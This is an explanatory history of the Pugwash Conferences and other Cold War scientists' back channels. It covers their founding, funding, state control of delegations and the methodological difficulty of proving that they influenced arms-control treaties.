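# Pugwash and the scientists' back channels in Cold War arms control

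## What were the Pugwash Conferences?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings at which scientists discuss how to reduce the danger of war, especially nuclear war. The first took place in July 1957 in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War spent several days discussing nuclear weapons. The meetings have continued since. "Pugwash" now refers to the conferences, the organisation that arranges them and its national groups.

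The organisation's own history, published by the Nobel Prize as *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 agreements on missile defence and biological weapons, among others. Historians are more cautious. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) points out that many of the relevant records remain classified, and that the influence of an informal channel is hard to assess in any case.

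### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than expected. Radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters, the crew fell ill, and one man died. The move from atomic to hydrogen bombs had been quick and secret, but Kraft and colleagues recount that fallout became a worldwide public issue after Bravo.

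Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist working in London, had left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, in 1944 when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. He deduced from the radioactivity on the fishing boat that the American device had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again), which explained why it produced so much fallout. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that he passed this finding to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met in a BBC studio in April 1954. Russell warned of the danger in a radio broadcast that December.

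The broadcast brought letters from scientists. In *Taking a Stand*, Nickerson (2013) shows from Russell's correspondence that the German physicist Max Born proposed a statement by Nobel laureates, and that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, insisted that it call for a conference. Russell was not keen on the conference at first. He wrote the statement and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it shortly before his death on 18 April 1955.

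Russell read the statement to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. The statement, which Pugwash now publishes as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), argues that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, because fallout spreads far beyond the cities that the bombs destroy. It concludes that war itself must be abolished, because even if the bombs were banned, both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. It still welcomes a ban as a first step, because any East-West agreement lowers tension and this one would lessen the fear of surprise attack.

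Eleven people signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right, but only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country.

### The meeting of July 1957

Turning the call for a conference into a meeting took two years. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already worked out an agenda. The organisers sent invitations for a meeting in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organisers then accepted an offer from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, his birthplace.

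Recruitment went badly. According to Nickerson, the organisers sent 64 invitations, 30 scientists accepted and 22 came. Rotblat said that many declined because of other engagements, some feared a hidden political motive, and a small minority thought that scientists had no business in such matters. Others had explained their doubts more fully two years earlier, in letters declining to sign the Manifesto. Niels Bohr asked what new information a declaration could contain when the perils were "common knowledge". The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn feared that the Soviet side would use it for propaganda, as it had used earlier peace resolutions.

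Some scientists who had declined to sign later attended the conferences. Pugwash (1958) lists the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha among the participants of September 1958, and the British cancer researcher Alexander Haddow went to the Moscow conference of 1960.

Of the 22 who came in 1957, seven were from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Fourteen were physicists. The rest included two chemists, two biophysicists, a geneticist, a psychiatrist and a lawyer. Several had worked on the Manhattan Project, among them Leo Szilard, who had tried in 1945 to stop the use of the bomb on cities. The leading Soviet participants, Alexander Topchiev and Dmitri Skobeltzyn, were senior figures in the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

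Only four of the Manifesto's signatories attended: Rotblat, Hermann Muller, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa. Russell stayed away but sent a recorded message, which the organisers played to the meeting, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*. Nobody came from India, the first choice of host, or from either German state. All 22 participants were men; Ruth Adams of the *Bulletin*, who helped to run the conference and later took part in 30 Pugwash meetings, attended as staff.

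The group met without the press in a Masonic lodge that normally served as a one-room schoolhouse. The meeting had no complete programme, and nobody had circulated papers in advance. Rabinowitch interpreted between English and Russian. Three committees dealt with the hazards of nuclear energy, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. Much of the talk took place outside, over meals and croquet. In *The First Pugwash*, which he drafted that August, Szilard dwells on informal discussions in which a man might answer only with a frown or a smile.

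The conference ended with a public statement, Pugwash (1957), which carried 20 names but not those of Szilard or the Canadian physicist John Foster. It judged the radiation hazard from the tests so far to be small compared with that from natural causes, though some areas might suffer far more than the average. It warned that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright, and that fallout would kill hundreds of millions more if the weapons were of the "dirty" kind. The statement repeated the Manifesto's demand for an end to war, but it also argued that trust between the powers would grow slowly, and so "even small agreements covering limited fields could be of great importance". Much of Pugwash's later work focused on such limited agreements.

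### How the conferences worked

The organisers had expected a single meeting, and Rotblat thought it would probably break up in disagreement. Instead the participants agreed to go on and set up a Continuing Committee of five: Russell as chairman, Powell and Rotblat from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union.

The committee first had to decide what kind of meeting to hold. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had sketched three models: large gatherings that would issue public resolutions to the world, smaller meetings to help scientists clarify their own thinking, and even smaller ones on immediate political problems, meant to influence governments. They polled British and American colleagues, few of whom wanted the large gatherings. Szilard pressed for meetings aimed at governments, while Rabinowitch wanted the kind that would help scientists clarify their thinking.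 After two days of heated debate in London in December 1957, the committee decided to hold both. Over time, Rabinowitch's preferred meetings became the annual conference, and the political meetings became small workshops, up to ten a year, each on one topic.

Participants in the Pugwash Conferences came by invitation and spoke only for themselves. The Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and one invitation did not guarantee another. Discussion followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not say who said it. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how carefully the committee arranged for informal discussion. Participants read each other's papers beforehand and debated them in plenary sessions. From 1961, working groups examined particular problems in more detail.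 The hosts also set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and organized banquets, concerts and walks in the evenings. Afterwards, participants were supposed to quietly pass on what they had learned to contacts in their own governments.

From 1958 the committee also encouraged scientists to form national groups. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each group organised activities in its own country, sent the committee a yearly report and paid it an agreed sum. In many countries the academy of sciences supported the group, which gave it standing and tied it to the state.

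Rotblat kept Pugwash running from London, as secretary from 1957 and as secretary general from 1959 to 1973, and he held the only permanent seat on the Continuing Committee. Pugwash had no constitution in its early years and no formal members. It kept going largely because a small circle of people telephoned, wrote to each other and met informally at scientific congresses. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

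### Why scientists could meet

Under Stalin, Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact. According to Rotblat, the first preparations for a joint conference began soon after Stalin died in March 1953. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* records that a Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting of scientists in London in August 1955. Even so, unofficial contacts of any kind between Americans and Soviets stayed rare throughout the Cold War, according to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023).

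Russell argued that an unofficial meeting was needed because government delegates were not free to say what they thought and official bodies worked too slowly for so urgent a problem. Rotblat said scientists could hold such a meeting because of their training. They knew one another in person or from published papers, trusted each other's integrity and were used to settling questions by evidence.

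This view has some merit, but it is a founder's. Kraft and Sachse, who worked from the archives, call the idea that scientists could set aside their national loyalties a myth, though a useful one. Delegates took national and bloc positions at every conference, especially during crises. In their view, the belief gave people a reason to attend and to return after a bad meeting.

Expertise also mattered, because physicists understood nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists needed the state's consent to travel, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had influence in Moscow, wanted its best people to attend. Evangelista adds that Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because leaders respected them, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. A private conversation with a senior Soviet academician was therefore more valuable to a Western visitor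 than the academician's unofficial status might suggest.

### Nuclear strategy and unofficial diplomacy

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It fails if the attacker believes he can escape retaliation, which a first strike attempts to do by destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. A second-strike force is the weapons a state could still use after such an attack. The American economist Walt Rostow, in a discussion after the 1960 Moscow conference whose record survives with the early Pugwash participant lists, described a secure second strike as a situation in which "we are not vulnerable to a surprise attack". If both sides have a secure force, neither gains by shooting first, but a side that doubts that its force would survive has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses the chance.

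A state that signs an agreement to limit weapons may cheat. Verification means checking that it does what it has promised. Some of this can be done from a distance, with satellites or with instruments that detect the tremor of an explosion. In an on-site inspection, foreign inspectors enter the country and look at the factory, base or test site. This can settle doubts that remain after monitoring from a distance, but it also lets a rival see military secrets, so a secretive government has a strong reason to refuse it.

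Track II dialogue is unofficial policy talk between people from rival states who do not negotiate for their governments. When serving officials take part, usually in a private capacity, diplomats call it Track 1.5. Pugwash belonged to Track II by its rules, but the boundary was loose. Kraft and Sachse note that governments began sending scientific and policy advisers to its conferences in the early 1960s. A back channel is a private route by which messages or ideas pass between governments outside formal diplomacy. A Pugwash meeting could be part of one only if someone there could reach people in power.

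### Parallel networks

Pugwash was the earliest of several unofficial networks that dealt with nuclear weapons, and some people took part in more than one. Another was the Dartmouth Conferences, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins initiated and which began at Dartmouth College in the United States in 1960. They brought together American and Soviet public figures, including writers, academics and business people, to discuss overall relations between the two countries.

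International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) came twenty years later, led by two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Evgenii Chazov. It argued mainly that doctors could do almost nothing for the injured after a nuclear war. IPPNW recruited doctors in large numbers and campaigned in public, whereas Pugwash kept to small private meetings.

| Network | Founded | Membership | Purpose |
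|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | 1957 | Invited scientists, later also policy specialists, from both blocs and non-aligned countries | Private discussion of nuclear weapons, disarmament and the prevention of war |
| Dartmouth Conferences | 1960 | American and Soviet public figures | Broad discussion of relations between the two countries |
| Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS) | 1960s | A small group of American and Soviet scientists and arms control specialists | Two-sided talks on arms control, as an offshoot of Pugwash |
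| Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) | 1980 | Scientists and security specialists appointed by the US National Academy of Sciences | Technical talks with a matching group from the Soviet Academy |
| IPPNW | 1980 | Physicians, through national associations | Public and political campaigning on the medical effects of nuclear war |

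## Who paid for the meetings, and who controlled the delegations?

Participants in the Pugwash Conferences were supposed to speak only for themselves, but someone had to pay for their hotels and fares, and governments decided who could enter or leave their countries. Communist governments also chose which scientists went.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Cyrus Eaton, who had made his fortune in steel and railways, had his own plans for Pugwash. In December 1954, months before the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, he announced that he would turn his house there into a "Thinkers' Lodge" where intellectuals could discuss world problems. The first group met in August 1955. A year later he brought together academics, diplomats and politicians from China, the Soviet Union, Israel, Iraq and the West to discuss the Middle East. These gatherings already had the closed sessions, the croquet and the rule that guests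 gave only their own opinions. Eaton saw the scientists' meeting of July 1957 as one in this series.

Cyrus Eaton paid for the first three scientists' conferences and helped with two more, and he wanted a say in what the scientists did. He urged the organisers to work with humanists and other non-scientists, and he sent them his own statements and those of Soviet leaders. In September 1959, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations, Eaton telegraphed the members of the Continuing Committee asking them to endorse the proposal immediately. Eugene Rabinowitch, a committee member, refused. He replied that scientists from both blocs could meet only if the conferences did not appear to take sides. He also thought the proposal unrealistic.

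Eaton's politics also hurt the scientists' reputation and their fundraising. In a television interview in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and conservative American commentators attacked the scientists' conferences along with him. The Ford Foundation turned down a request for funds, partly because it thought Pugwash was too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying enough. In May 1960 news broke that Eaton would receive the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. The same month Edith Russell, Bertrand's wife, complained that a volume of conference proceedings from Eaton's office called Eaton the founder of the movement.

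When the committee discussed Eaton that June, its Soviet members defended him. Topchiev said that the others were exaggerating the problem and that people in the Soviet Union thought highly of him. The committee decided against an open break and agreed to have a "true history" of Pugwash written. Rotblat's 1962 account traced the conferences to scientists alone and reduced Eaton to a source of money and practical help. This is a good reason to read the organisation's own histories with some care.

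The break with Eaton came anyway, and according to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible*, the last straw was a news agency report of 13 September 1960. In it Eaton spoke of "his" scientists' conference and said it would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American members of the committee wrote to the newspapers that Eaton would in future attend only as a guest. They also suggested dropping the name Pugwash. The Soviet members opposed this, and the committee left the choice to the national groups. The American group called its meetings "Conferences on Science and World Affairs".

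### Foundation grants and near insolvency

The committee had begun to look for other donors before it broke with Eaton, but it remained short of money. National groups paid for their own members' travel, and the committee topped up fares when it could. The shortage kept some scientists away, especially those from remote countries. For years the organisation put off opening a central office because its finances were uncertain.

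The American group's accounts show that it ran on small sums. In 1963 its leaders estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, roughly half a million dollars in today's money, but in most years they managed on about half that. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. By October 1965 it had about $12,400 and expected $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, but it faced $26,450 in expenses, which left it about $9,000 short. The Ford Foundation, which had earlier refused to help, then began to give substantial support, at one point about $20,000 a year. By the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000.

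Kraft and Sachse link the shortage of money to American anti-communism, since funders who feared association with the left gave to less contentious causes. There is little evidence that any donor got the scientists to adopt a position, and Eaton, who tried hardest, failed. Donors had more influence through what they refused to fund, because an organisation that depended on cautious foundations had one more reason to keep to technical subjects and avoid public campaigns.

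### Party control in the Soviet bloc

In the mid-1950s a few Soviet scientists began to attend conferences abroad. Their participation soon became official and strategic, according to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. Pugwash fitted this pattern. Kraft and Sachse have no doubt that Moscow saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. They report that the Soviet state chose participants it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The Communist Party was campaigning at the time for complete disarmament and a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, which is the background to Fabian Lüscher's chapter *Party, Peers, Publicity*.

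East German records show in more detail how such control worked. According to Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, the ruling party entrusted Pugwash to Günther Rienäcker, a chemist and loyal party man. After the 1958 Vienna conference, he strongly recommended Pugwash in a report to the Academy of Sciences and the Politburo, and from then on East German participants routinely filed reports with the party. The scientists themselves wanted to attend because their country was isolated and the conferences gave them a rare chance to meet colleagues from abroad.

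It is harder to establish what the security services gained from the meetings. Pugwash's leaders knew that outsiders associated the conferences with spying, and they preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone, so historians have fewer papers to read. One partly known case is that of Heinz Barwich, an East German nuclear physicist who attended the 1960 Moscow conference but missed the next ones, in Vermont in 1961, which he had been due to attend. The historian Paul Maddrell believes that Barwich was already passing information to the CIA, and that the East German authorities suspected him and kept him at home. Barwich defected to the United States in 1964.

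The evidence that control loosened in the 1960s is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Soviet members of the committee did form friendships with Western members, and Topchiev was close to both Rotblat and Rabinowitch. Lev Artsimovich, a Soviet physicist who joined the committee in 1963, later recalled that he came to see official diplomacy as an "outdated chariot". Kraft and Sachse describe Soviet participants as loyal to both the party and Pugwash, and sometimes uneasy about holding both loyalties. This suggests that scientists could use some judgement of their own, but the state still decided who could travel.

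### Western suspicion and Western advisers

Western governments did not choose participants in this way, but many officials distrusted those who went. In May 1961 the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences. The study devoted twelve pages to Eaton and accused Russell of setting an anti-American tone, but said much less about the scientists.

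The organisers had expected such attacks from the start. Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, attended the July 1957 meeting, but he, Rotblat and Russell agreed not to count him as a participant so that the group would look more centrist. The official total is therefore 22, not 23. Later, senior American and British members made sure that Western delegations included conservatives and people with government ties.

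Pugwash's leaders hoped that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who attended the London meeting of December 1957, would give it standing in West Germany. But he and other senior members of the Max Planck Society, the country's leading research organisation, kept their distance, partly because the government in Bonn disliked Pugwash. They had already angered Chancellor Konrad Adenauer earlier in 1957 by criticising his nuclear weapons policy. Two physicists from outside the society, Gerd Burkhardt and Werner Kliefoth, built up the West German group instead.

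Western states could also control attendance by refusing entry. Bonn refused to recognise East Germany, and NATO countries did not accept its passports. To visit a NATO country, East Germans had to apply to an Allied office in West Berlin for a travel document that gave their nationality as "presumed German". In 1962 the office refused documents to the East Germans who had planned to attend the London conference.

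Around the time of the Moscow conference of 1960, officials in Washington and London who had seen Pugwash as a nuisance began to see it as a possible way to talk to the Soviet Union, though they still distrusted it. American participants soon included Walt Rostow, Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. British participants included Solly Zuckerman, a government scientific adviser, and John Cockcroft, a leading figure in the country's nuclear programme. Kraft and colleagues note that heads of state also began to send messages of support in the 1960s, and that these became part of the opening ceremony.

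Kraft and Sachse say that much about this change remains to be investigated, and they name advisers who came but don't count them. Those they name were senior, and their presence brought Western delegations closer to their governments. Their earlier distance had been a weakness compared with the Soviet side. The advisers' presence also weakened the claim that everyone came as a private individual. Some governments sent people to find out what happened at the meetings, and some tried to influence it.

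### China and the "German problem"

Until 1962 only Americans, Soviets and Britons sat on the Continuing Committee. That year the West German group complained that the three powers dominated discussions and that scientists from smaller countries had only a marginal part in them. Some participants from outside the three powers used Pugwash for their own purposes, or left when it no longer suited them.

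China stopped sending participants to Pugwash after 1960. Its government had been well disposed towards Pugwash, partly because it liked Eaton's views and his 1956 meeting had included a Chinese guest. Kraft attributes the decision to Beijing's worsening relations with Moscow and to the start of its own atomic weapons project. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so Pugwash lost its Chinese participants when talks with them might have mattered most.

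From 1959 a European Pugwash Group of ten to fifteen scientists met about twice a year, usually in Geneva. Two wealthy Americans with homes there, Martin Kaplan and James Wise, paid for the meetings. The group began with Western Europeans and from 1961 also invited colleagues from the Eastern bloc and non-aligned countries. Its members cared most about the "German problem", meaning Germany's division, disputed eastern border and rearmament. Rotblat attended every meeting and carried ideas between the group and the Continuing Committee.

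The refusal of travel documents in 1962 gave the group something practical to do. Max Steenbeck, an East German physicist who had written a paper for the London conference, was furious. That December he and Kliefoth discussed the travel restrictions in Göttingen, at a party for Max Born's eightieth birthday. Kliefoth then suggested to Rotblat that Pugwash meet in neutral countries. Kliefoth had already warned Rotblat that no German on either side could openly arrange talks with the other, and that scientists from other countries would have to do it.

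In March 1963 sixteen scientists from twelve countries met in Geneva to discuss military disengagement in Europe, and the Germans also talked privately. As a result, the Continuing Committee agreed to favour conference sites that did not cause visa problems, and the next three conferences took place in Yugoslavia, India and Czechoslovakia, where East Germans could go. Burkhardt and Steenbeck also agreed to write a joint paper on the German problem for the conference at Dubrovnik that September.

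Unusually, Steenbeck and Burkhardt wrote some passages of their paper together and set out their disagreements in separate ones, which mostly repeated the official positions of Bonn and East Berlin. Steenbeck condemned West German rearmament. Burkhardt criticised his own government for encouraging hopes that Germany would recover the territory it had lost to Poland. But both men accepted that reunification was an illusion for the foreseeable future and should wait until East-West relations had improved. Even so, the East German censors apparently delayed Steenbeck's post, and Rienäcker went to Dubrovnik in his place. Steenbeck seems never to have attended a Pugwash conference.

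A working group at Dubrovnik, with members from both German states, then went further and called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone covering Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two Germanies. Poland's government had proposed such a zone in 1957, and Adenauer rejected the idea because it conflicted with his view of West Germany's role in NATO. Dubrovnik and the Czechoslovak conference of 1964 also produced sharp criticism of the Western alliance, and this criticism prompted renewed American attacks on Pugwash.

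In 1965 the Europeans obtained a study group on European security, which met eight times up to May 1968. The Continuing Committee grew worried about the group's independence and the weight of Eastern Europeans in it, and closed it in 1968.

These discussions relate to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, mainly because they dealt with the same subject. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to address West Germany's access to them, and the Dubrovnik group presented its zone partly as a way to slow proliferation. The German physicists' paper reached political circles in both states, but Kraft has not established how either government responded, and nothing in her account connects the paper or the study group to a clause of the treaty. The Europeans' more modest achievement was to get Germans from both sides to discuss the question together before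 their governments would.

### Did Pugwash serve Soviet policy?

The Senate subcommittee's accusation has long persisted. Kraft and colleagues cite later critics who treated Western scientists campaigning for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, or even as threats to liberal democracy. Notable among these critics is the historian Jeffrey Herf, in his work on the West German peace movement.

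The charge accurately describes what Moscow wanted. The party sent people it trusted and expected them to be useful, and at times they were. The Dubrovnik proposal was close to what Eastern governments were asking for, and Eastern bloc newspapers covered the conferences generously. But the proposal also had sincere Western supporters, including Burkhardt, so the overlap does not prove manipulation.

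The charge is much weaker as a description of what Moscow got. The committee did not endorse Khrushchev's disarmament plan, even though its main donor asked it to. The Vienna Declaration of 1958, the fullest early statement of Pugwash's aims, held that arms reductions had to wait for mutual trust, a position nearer to the American one than the Soviet. The Soviet members could not save Eaton, and the committee shut down the study group in which Eastern Europeans had become strong. Kraft and colleagues add that Eastern bloc attempts to influence Western debates are well documented, but their effect on policy is far from clear.

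A milder version of the charge, that a government excludes some people when it chooses the delegates, is harder to answer. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. The 1982 letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada for which he intended it, according to the conference abstract *Two Letters to the Pugwash*. The abstract treats the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of Pugwash's own limits.

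Pugwash's defenders reply that only a channel close to a country's leaders can reach them. The centralised Soviet system that limited scientists' freedom to dissent also gave them easier access to their leaders, which Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength". Pugwash's Western leaders guarded against manipulation but stayed on good terms with Topchiev and Skobeltzyn, because they understood that a delegation of independent-minded Soviet outsiders, had one been possible, could have told them little about the Kremlin and carried nothing back to it.

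The reply is convincing about the Soviet side, but "only" is too strong. Norman Cousins, a private American citizen, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963 because both leaders were willing to use him. Closeness to power also had a drawback, since a man whom the party picked for his reliability might hesitate to report an argument against its policy. The debriefings gave him a route to the leadership, but whether he used it to tell them something unwelcome has to be settled case by case.

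## How can one tell whether talks among scientists changed policy?

Pugwash participants discussed nuclear testing from their first meeting in 1957, and in 1963 governments signed a partial test ban. That sequence alone does not show that the scientists helped, because the governments had their own reasons to sign and their own advisers. To credit the scientists, one has to trace an idea from the people who first held it to the leaders who acted on it, and then ask what those leaders would have done without it.

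Talks among scientists can change policy in four steps. Experts on one side have an idea, they persuade experts on the other side, those experts take it to their leaders, and it changes a decision. The last step requires that the decision would have been different, or would have come later, without the idea.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea exists on one side | Papers or minutes from before the meeting set it out | Experts on the other side had already argued the same thing |
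| It persuades experts on the other side | Someone argues against it, meets its supporters, and later argues for it | He held the view all along, or took it from somewhere else |
| It reaches their leaders | Letters, reports or meetings put the argument before someone who could decide | The experts had no access, or left the argument out of their reports |
| It changes a decision | Leaders act after hearing the argument, and follow it in ways that their other motives do not explain | They had already decided, or had enough other reasons |

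The party briefed Soviet delegations, so a delegation that suddenly agreed with the Americans might have been following new instructions rather than persuaded by the talks. In that case, a change in Soviet policy caused the scientists' change of position, not the reverse. Historians can tell which happened if dated records show whether the scientists or the leadership changed position first.

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) lists, in a note, Communist Party archive documents that are a good example of how scientists' access to leaders can be traced by date. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that would help resolve technical disagreements in the official test ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a colleague proposed to the party's Central Committee that a delegation attend. The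 proposal came before the committee's Secretariat on 23 February. A suggestion from Rotblat could therefore reach the top of the party in seven weeks, but this one concerned only whether Soviet scientists should attend a meeting, a much smaller question than whether the Soviet Union should stop testing.

A leader's own words are weaker evidence of the scientists' influence than they seem. If he repeats the scientists' argument to the other side's diplomats, he may believe it, or he may have chosen it because he knows they will like it.

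### Three theories of expert influence

Political scientists have studied how experts influence governments in many fields, from whaling to banking. In the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) calls the experts who matter most an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

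Governments turn to experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis or a failed policy. The experts explain how the problem works and propose solutions, and some gain official posts where they can keep advising.

By this definition Pugwash as a whole was not an epistemic community. Its participants wanted to prevent nuclear war, but Americans and Soviets often disagreed about which weapons made war more likely. The conferences are better seen as a place where members of such a community could meet people who did not yet share their beliefs.

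Haas also describes a disagreement about what leaders do with advice. Scholars who study organisations expect uncertain leaders to defer to anyone with credible technical knowledge. Others, who start from politics, expect leaders to accept only advice that serves goals they already have. This political view seriously challenges the claims made for Pugwash, because a leader might have used the scientists' argument to justify something he already wanted to do. Haas adds that earlier studies of scientists' influence on American policy and regulation had found it slight and short-lived.

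Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the theory to nuclear weapons. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and models, which an American group of strategists and scientists supplied. The group's factions had enough common ground to unite against their rivals. The American government chose the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The ideas then spread to Moscow, and the two governments built them into the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles.

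If Adler is right, the ideas could have reached Moscow through American officials in negotiations or through American scientists in private talks. Anyone who credits the private talks therefore has to show that Soviet leaders heard the argument from their own scientists before hearing it from American officials, or that they believed the scientists when they would not have believed the officials.

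In Evangelista's theory, an idea's path into policy depends on the state that receives it. Advocates have difficulty reaching policymakers in a centralised state such as the Soviet Union, because only a few people make policy and the state controls who can approach them. Once persuaded, those few can act quickly. Access was easy in the United States, where an advocate could try officials, members of Congress, newspapers or the public. His opponents could do the same, so he needed a coalition strong enough to beat them.

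The theory predicts that activists lose influence when a centralised state opens up, and Evangelista finds that this happened in Moscow. Supporters of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to adopt them. However, the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, which makes it hard to separate the effect of openness from that of other changes.

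Evidence of the scientists' influence may be missing in Moscow, where the decisive step might have been one conversation that nobody wrote down. In Washington there are hearings, votes and budgets to read, but many groups worked on the same decision and each can claim credit.

In all three theories, governments make the decision. Adler and Haas (1992) write that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts helped create (*Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, a Spanish translation of the special issue's conclusion).

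### Direct influence and the climate of opinion

Experts can influence a government directly, by persuading it to take a particular step. They can also change what officials and their advisers regard as sensible. Haas similarly notes that experts may tell decision makers what their country's interests are, or may point out which features of a problem matter and let decision makers work out those interests themselves. An official who has absorbed the idea that a rival's fear of attack endangers his own country may apply it to many decisions without remembering where he got it.

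Pugwash probably had some effect on the climate of opinion, since it brought well-connected people together for years. But this kind of influence is very hard to test, because it has no clear date and officials also read books and journals and lived through crises. The best evidence would come from comparison. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations in which a group of experts was active with those in which it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. If Soviet officials who knew the Pugwash scientists took up an idea years before similar officials who did not know them, that would be some evidence of Pugwash's influence.

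The background roles that Pugwash's own history claims need to be assessed separately from any claim that its arguments changed a government's decision about a treaty. Pugwash may have played most of those roles even if it changed no such decision.

### Why the last link is the hardest

Some invented numbers show how uncertainty builds up along the four links. Suppose a historian studying a treaty puts the probability that the idea first existed among American scientists at 0.9. If it did, she thinks the chance that it persuaded Soviet scientists is 0.8. If they were persuaded, the chance that they took it to their leaders is 0.6, and if they did that, the chance that it changed the decision is 0.5. Each figure assumes that the earlier links hold, so she can multiply them:

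0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 0.22.

She thinks each step has a probability of at least 0.5, but the probability of the whole account is below 0.25. If she then found letters that put the first two steps beyond doubt, it would rise only to 0.30. Even if she proved the first three, it could not go above 0.5, because she still wouldn't know what the leaders would have done without the advice.

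Pugwash conference papers and participants' recollections contain much more about who argued what and who changed their minds than about why a leader made a decision. A writer with fifty pages on the scientists' conversations and two on the leaders' reasons can easily seem to have proved more than he has.

### Millionshchikov's memorandum

On 24 September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a memorandum on Pugwash's first fifteen years for the governing body of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He credited Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty (which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor), the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty, and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Evangelista found the memorandum among Millionshchikov's papers.

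Millionshchikov had an obvious interest in this conclusion. He was reporting on his own work to an institution whose support he needed, a few months after the superpowers had signed the last two agreements on his list. His list overlaps heavily with the one in Pugwash's own history, but both come from inside the organisation, so neither independently confirms the other.

The memorandum is still useful because Millionshchikov wrote it at the time, for colleagues rather than the public, and chose his words more carefully than the list suggests. He claimed that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals, which "were used in working out international agreements and treaties". He did not claim that the treaties depended on those proposals. He also wrote that the meetings mattered because informed people could talk there and then unofficially brief the government bodies responsible. For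 the third link, this shows that a senior Soviet participant saw such briefings as part of Pugwash's purpose. It does not establish what anyone told the government about a particular treaty, or whether the government listened.

### Memories and secret archives

Much of the other testimony comes from interviews long after the events. For his 1995 article, Evangelista interviewed Rotblat in 1990 and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who took part in many of the early contacts, in 1993. Participants can often describe who met whom and how a discussion went better than any document can. They are less reliable on why Soviet leaders acted, because they were not present when those leaders made their decisions and had devoted years to talks they believed mattered. When two participants tell the same story, one may have heard it from the other.

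Soviet party records that became available in the early 1990s made it possible to check some of these accounts, but other records are still closed. If a full and open file on a decision contains no trace of the scientists' argument, that is good evidence that the argument played little part. We can infer almost nothing from the lack of a document when the file is closed, and certainly not that the scientists had secret influence.

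### Choosing cases and ruling out other causes

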